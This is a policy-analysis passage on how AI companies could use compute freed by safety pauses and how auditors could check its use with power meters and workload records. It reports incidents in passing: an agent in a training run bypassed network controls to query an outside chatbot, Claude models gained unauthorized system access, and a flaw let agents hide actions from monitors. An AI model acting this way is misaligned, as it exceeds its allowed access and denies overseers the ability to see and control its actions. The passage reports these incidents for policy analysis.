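Some of the 17 MW would already be in use, because OpenAI was already monitoring the work it considered riskiest. The overhead also varies a lot between workloads. Still, a safety rule that requires such monitoring can reduce research by more than the 2% implied by the August figures.

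### The later pauses

| Pause or delay | What stopped | What continued or resumed |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July to August | RL on the latest models for deployment, for two weeks; the largest planned RL run, until August 28 | Smaller training runs and evaluations |
| Anthropic, disclosed August 31 | Higher-risk RL environments for unreleased models, for several weeks | Most RL had resumed by the time of the announcement |
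| OpenAI, late September | Training, evaluation and tool-using inference with its most capable models | RL and internal inference resumed on October 1 |
| Anthropic, announced November 30 | Pretraining of its next frontier model, moved from November to January | Current models stayed available |

OpenAI ended its summer restrictions in stages. Its *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the large RL run restarted on August 28, while some smaller experimental runs were still on hold on September 1. A company can therefore return most of its capacity to frontier training and still truthfully say that part of its pause continues.

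The September pause was broader. An agent in a training run had used a gap in OpenAI's network controls to send questions to an outside chatbot. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* quotes OpenAI as saying it stopped the affected run and then decided to pause all other training, evaluation and tool use with its most capable models. The 11 days in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* run from September 20, the day of the incident, to October 1. The wider pause was probably shorter, since OpenAI decided on it later.

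OpenAI used some of the capacity for security work, running teams of agents to test whether they could escape from its research environments. The amount used is unknown. The pause did not cover less capable models, so researchers could have switched to them, as they did in August. The September pause covered more kinds of work, so figures for it would test substitution better than the ones OpenAI published.

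Anthropic has said more about how it reassigned its staff than about how it used its chips. It paused some AI training after Claude models gained unauthorized access to real computer systems, in incidents described in its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). OODA Loop reports that some high-risk RL environments were still on hold at the end of August, until staff had reviewed them or updated the monitoring tools. By then Anthropic had moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and had given security work to pretraining researchers, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). Gizmodo notes that this effort began in April, so the summer incidents didn't cause all of it.

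Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic moved more than 100 further employees to safety projects in November. Moving people doesn't necessarily move compute. If a pretraining team loses a third of its members but keeps its chips, each remaining researcher has 50% more compute, and research agents can take over some of the departed researchers' work. Such reassignments therefore don't show that safety research received more power.

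The November delay also differs from the other pauses because Anthropic made it before the run began. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, quotes Dario Amodei's reason, which was to improve the security of the model's weights and "the quality of its alignment". Anthropic had no half-finished run to save and could plan other work for the chips. Nobody outside the company knows how large the run will be. If it needed only as much power as the middle estimate for GPT-4.5, a delay of six weeks would free 91 MW for that time. Serving customers with it could earn:

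91 MW × $50 million × 42 ÷ 365 ≈ $520 million

This uses Dylan Patel's highest figure for Anthropic's revenue per megawatt and assumes that the additional customers pay as much as the average customer. Anthropic could also spend the six weeks on experiments that improve the run. The finished model would then still arrive late, but Anthropic would lose less than six weeks of progress.

### When idle training chips can serve customers

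Most chips that train a model can also run it. As Ord points out, a developer can use the many chips behind a training run to serve many copies of the finished model. Chips that can run a model are less often able to train one. OpenAI has arranged for 750 MW of capacity from the chipmaker Cerebras for low-latency inference, according to Tom's Hardware. If a rule stopped OpenAI from serving customers with a particular model, the Cerebras hardware would be a poor replacement for the Nvidia chips in its training clusters.

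To shift the freed power to customers, a developer also needs customers who are waiting. OpenAI had them in September 2026, when heavy use of Astra led it to stop accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan. Siddiqui reported this on September 11 in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (2026), just over a week before the incident that led to the next pause. That pause could have freed chips for new subscribers, but OpenAI doesn't seem to have said whether it did.

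Chips freed by a short pause are difficult to switch to serving customers. A six-week delay with a planned end is much easier to use. OpenAI didn't know in advance how long its September pause would last, because that depended on repairs and further tests. If moving chips to customers had taken four days, and moving them back another four, an 11-day pause would have left three days of service. A company could still use a short pause to process work that customers don't need immediately, or to raise usage limits for a few days, but it couldn't safely promise new subscribers capacity that it might want back the following week.

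Security measures can prevent a company from switching a paused research cluster to serving customers. OpenAI has isolated its riskier research work from the internet, and Anthropic has set up highly restricted clusters for its most sensitive models. Serving customers from such a cluster would mean accepting requests from outside, which would remove some of its protection. The company could reconfigure the hardware for ordinary service, but that takes time, and it would have to reverse the changes before resuming training.

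The rule may also cover serving customers. After August 7, OpenAI required monitoring whenever Astra used tools, not just during training and evaluation. Under such a rule, a developer that lacks enough monitoring for a model can't simply use the freed power to serve that model to customers. It could use the power to serve an older model, if customers want more of it.

### What a rule would have to say about freed capacity

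Take the developer with 1,000 MW from the previous section, which gives 620 MW to capability research, 340 MW to customers and 40 MW to safety research. Suppose that a rule stops a frontier training run that uses 200 MW, and that it lasts for three months. The effect depends on what the developer does with the 200 MW:

| New use | Result over three months |
|---|---|
| Other capability research | Its compute rises from 420 MW to 620 MW, and its effort by about 30% |
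| Customers | $1.05 billion more revenue at OpenAI's average, or $2.5 billion at $50 million per megawatt |
| Safety research | Its compute rises sixfold, from 40 MW to 240 MW |
| None | About $700 million spent on unused capacity |

The 30% assumes, as before, that compute makes up two-thirds of the research budget:

(620 ÷ 420)^(2/3) ≈ 1.30

Three months at that rate adds nearly a month's worth of other capability research, and the developer can use the results in the postponed run when the rule ends. A rule against one training run would therefore slow the company by less time than the rule lasts, though it might still be worthwhile, for instance if that run is especially dangerous.

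A broader rule leaves a developer fewer substitutes for the work it restricts. A developer can respond to a limit on one model by training another, as OpenAI did, or to a limit on large runs by doing more small ones. Even under a ban on all training, it could improve results by giving its existing models more time on each task. Villalobos and Atkinson's work, as Ord summarizes it, suggests that ten times as much inference on a task can help as much as three to ten times as much pretraining compute, though the gains often level off after inference has grown by a few factors of ten. A limit on all compute for capability research would prevent these substitutions, but an auditor would have to decide which work counts as capability research.

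A developer that stops training could also lease its chips to a competitor, as SpaceX did with Colossus 1. If the rule applied to only one company, the competitor might then use the power for the same kind of training. This is an argument for rules that cover the whole industry, or at least for restrictions on leasing out capacity that a pause has freed.

OpenAI writes that discussions about the pace of AI should include how compute under new controls "can best be used", but it doesn't propose an answer. Amodei's proposals mainly concern who may stop a company. Mathur's five principles include independent testing, evaluators with the same access as employees, limits on AI systems that improve AI, and regulators with the power to block internal training. None of them concerns what a company may do with the compute afterward. According to Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating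 its own work*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wants slowdowns to become common and outside auditors or government agencies to enforce safety standards.

In Dean and Larsen's example of a slowdown, most of the freed compute goes to customers. Setting a minimum share for safety would also direct some of it to safety work. Serving customers keeps the company earning money, so it has less reason to resist the rule. But that revenue can pay for more research after the slowdown ends.

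Safety research may not be able to absorb a sudden sixfold increase in compute, though it seems the natural place to use it. Researchers need time to design useful experiments, and a team that knows it will lose the chips in three months has little reason to start a long project. Pachocki considers the need to build defenses against dangerous AI the strongest argument for continuing to train much smarter models quickly. A rule that let companies use freed compute for defense could therefore permit much of the training it was meant to stop.

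### What a power meter can show

Leaving chips idle is the most expensive option in the example, but it is the easiest for an outsider to check. At the power draws that Newkirk and colleagues measured for servers with eight H100s, the 63,000 chips in the middle estimate for GPT-4.5 would need:

Idle: 7,875 servers × 1.8 kW ≈ 14 MW

Training: 7,875 servers × 7.8 kW ≈ 61 MW

An inspector with a meter at the site could easily see that difference, but substitution would be harder to detect. When Astra lost more than half of its GPUs in August, OpenAI's total allocation for RL fell by only about 2%. Ordinary changes in workload could hide a 2% change in power, so a meter would have shown little sign of Astra's loss.

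Power can also set an upper limit on how much calculation a site has done. Ord mentions a US executive order, since rescinded, that required companies to report models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Suppose that each H100 performs 400 trillion operations a second in training, about a fifth of its rated 8-bit peak, and takes 1.45 kW:

10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^14) ÷ 3,600 ≈ 69 million chip-hours

69 million × 1.45 kW ≈ 100 GWh

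A 10 MW site would need almost 14 months for such a run, so an inspector could rule out a completed run in its first six months. A 600 MW campus would need only about a week, so its meter could show that it was able to train the model but not that it did. Newer chips need less electricity for the same calculation, so an inspector must also know which chips are installed. Meters at the largest campuses would not record any inference at smaller sites.

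Customer demand rises and falls over the day, which might provide another clue to how a company uses its power. But if research agents run experiments during the quiet hours, the company's power use might stay almost constant even as its chips switch between tasks.

| Question | Power draw alone | Workload records |
|---|---|---|
| Are the chips idle? | Yes, if the site is metered | Yes |
| Did a training run exceed a limit? | Can sometimes rule it out | Yes, if the records are complete |
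| Do the chips serve customers or research? | At best a guess | Yes |
| Which model are they training or running? | No | Yes |
| Is the work for safety or capability? | No | Only with a description of the project and someone to judge it |

Workload records would have to show which model each job used, how many chips it took and for how long, and what it was for. Dean and Larsen's proposed logs contain much of this. Because the company writes the records, an auditor needs ways to check them, and one way is to compare them with the site's power draw. If the recorded jobs account for 60 MW and the site draws 90 MW, the auditor can ask what used the other 30 MW. This check would not catch a falsely labeled job, because training Astra and training another model can need the same power.

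Auditors with access to a company's internal systems could check labels against the code and with the people responsible for it. Even then, the records may have gaps. In a pilot review earlier in 2026, METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research organization, found a flaw that agents at OpenAI could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitors. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI says it has patched all the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the patches.
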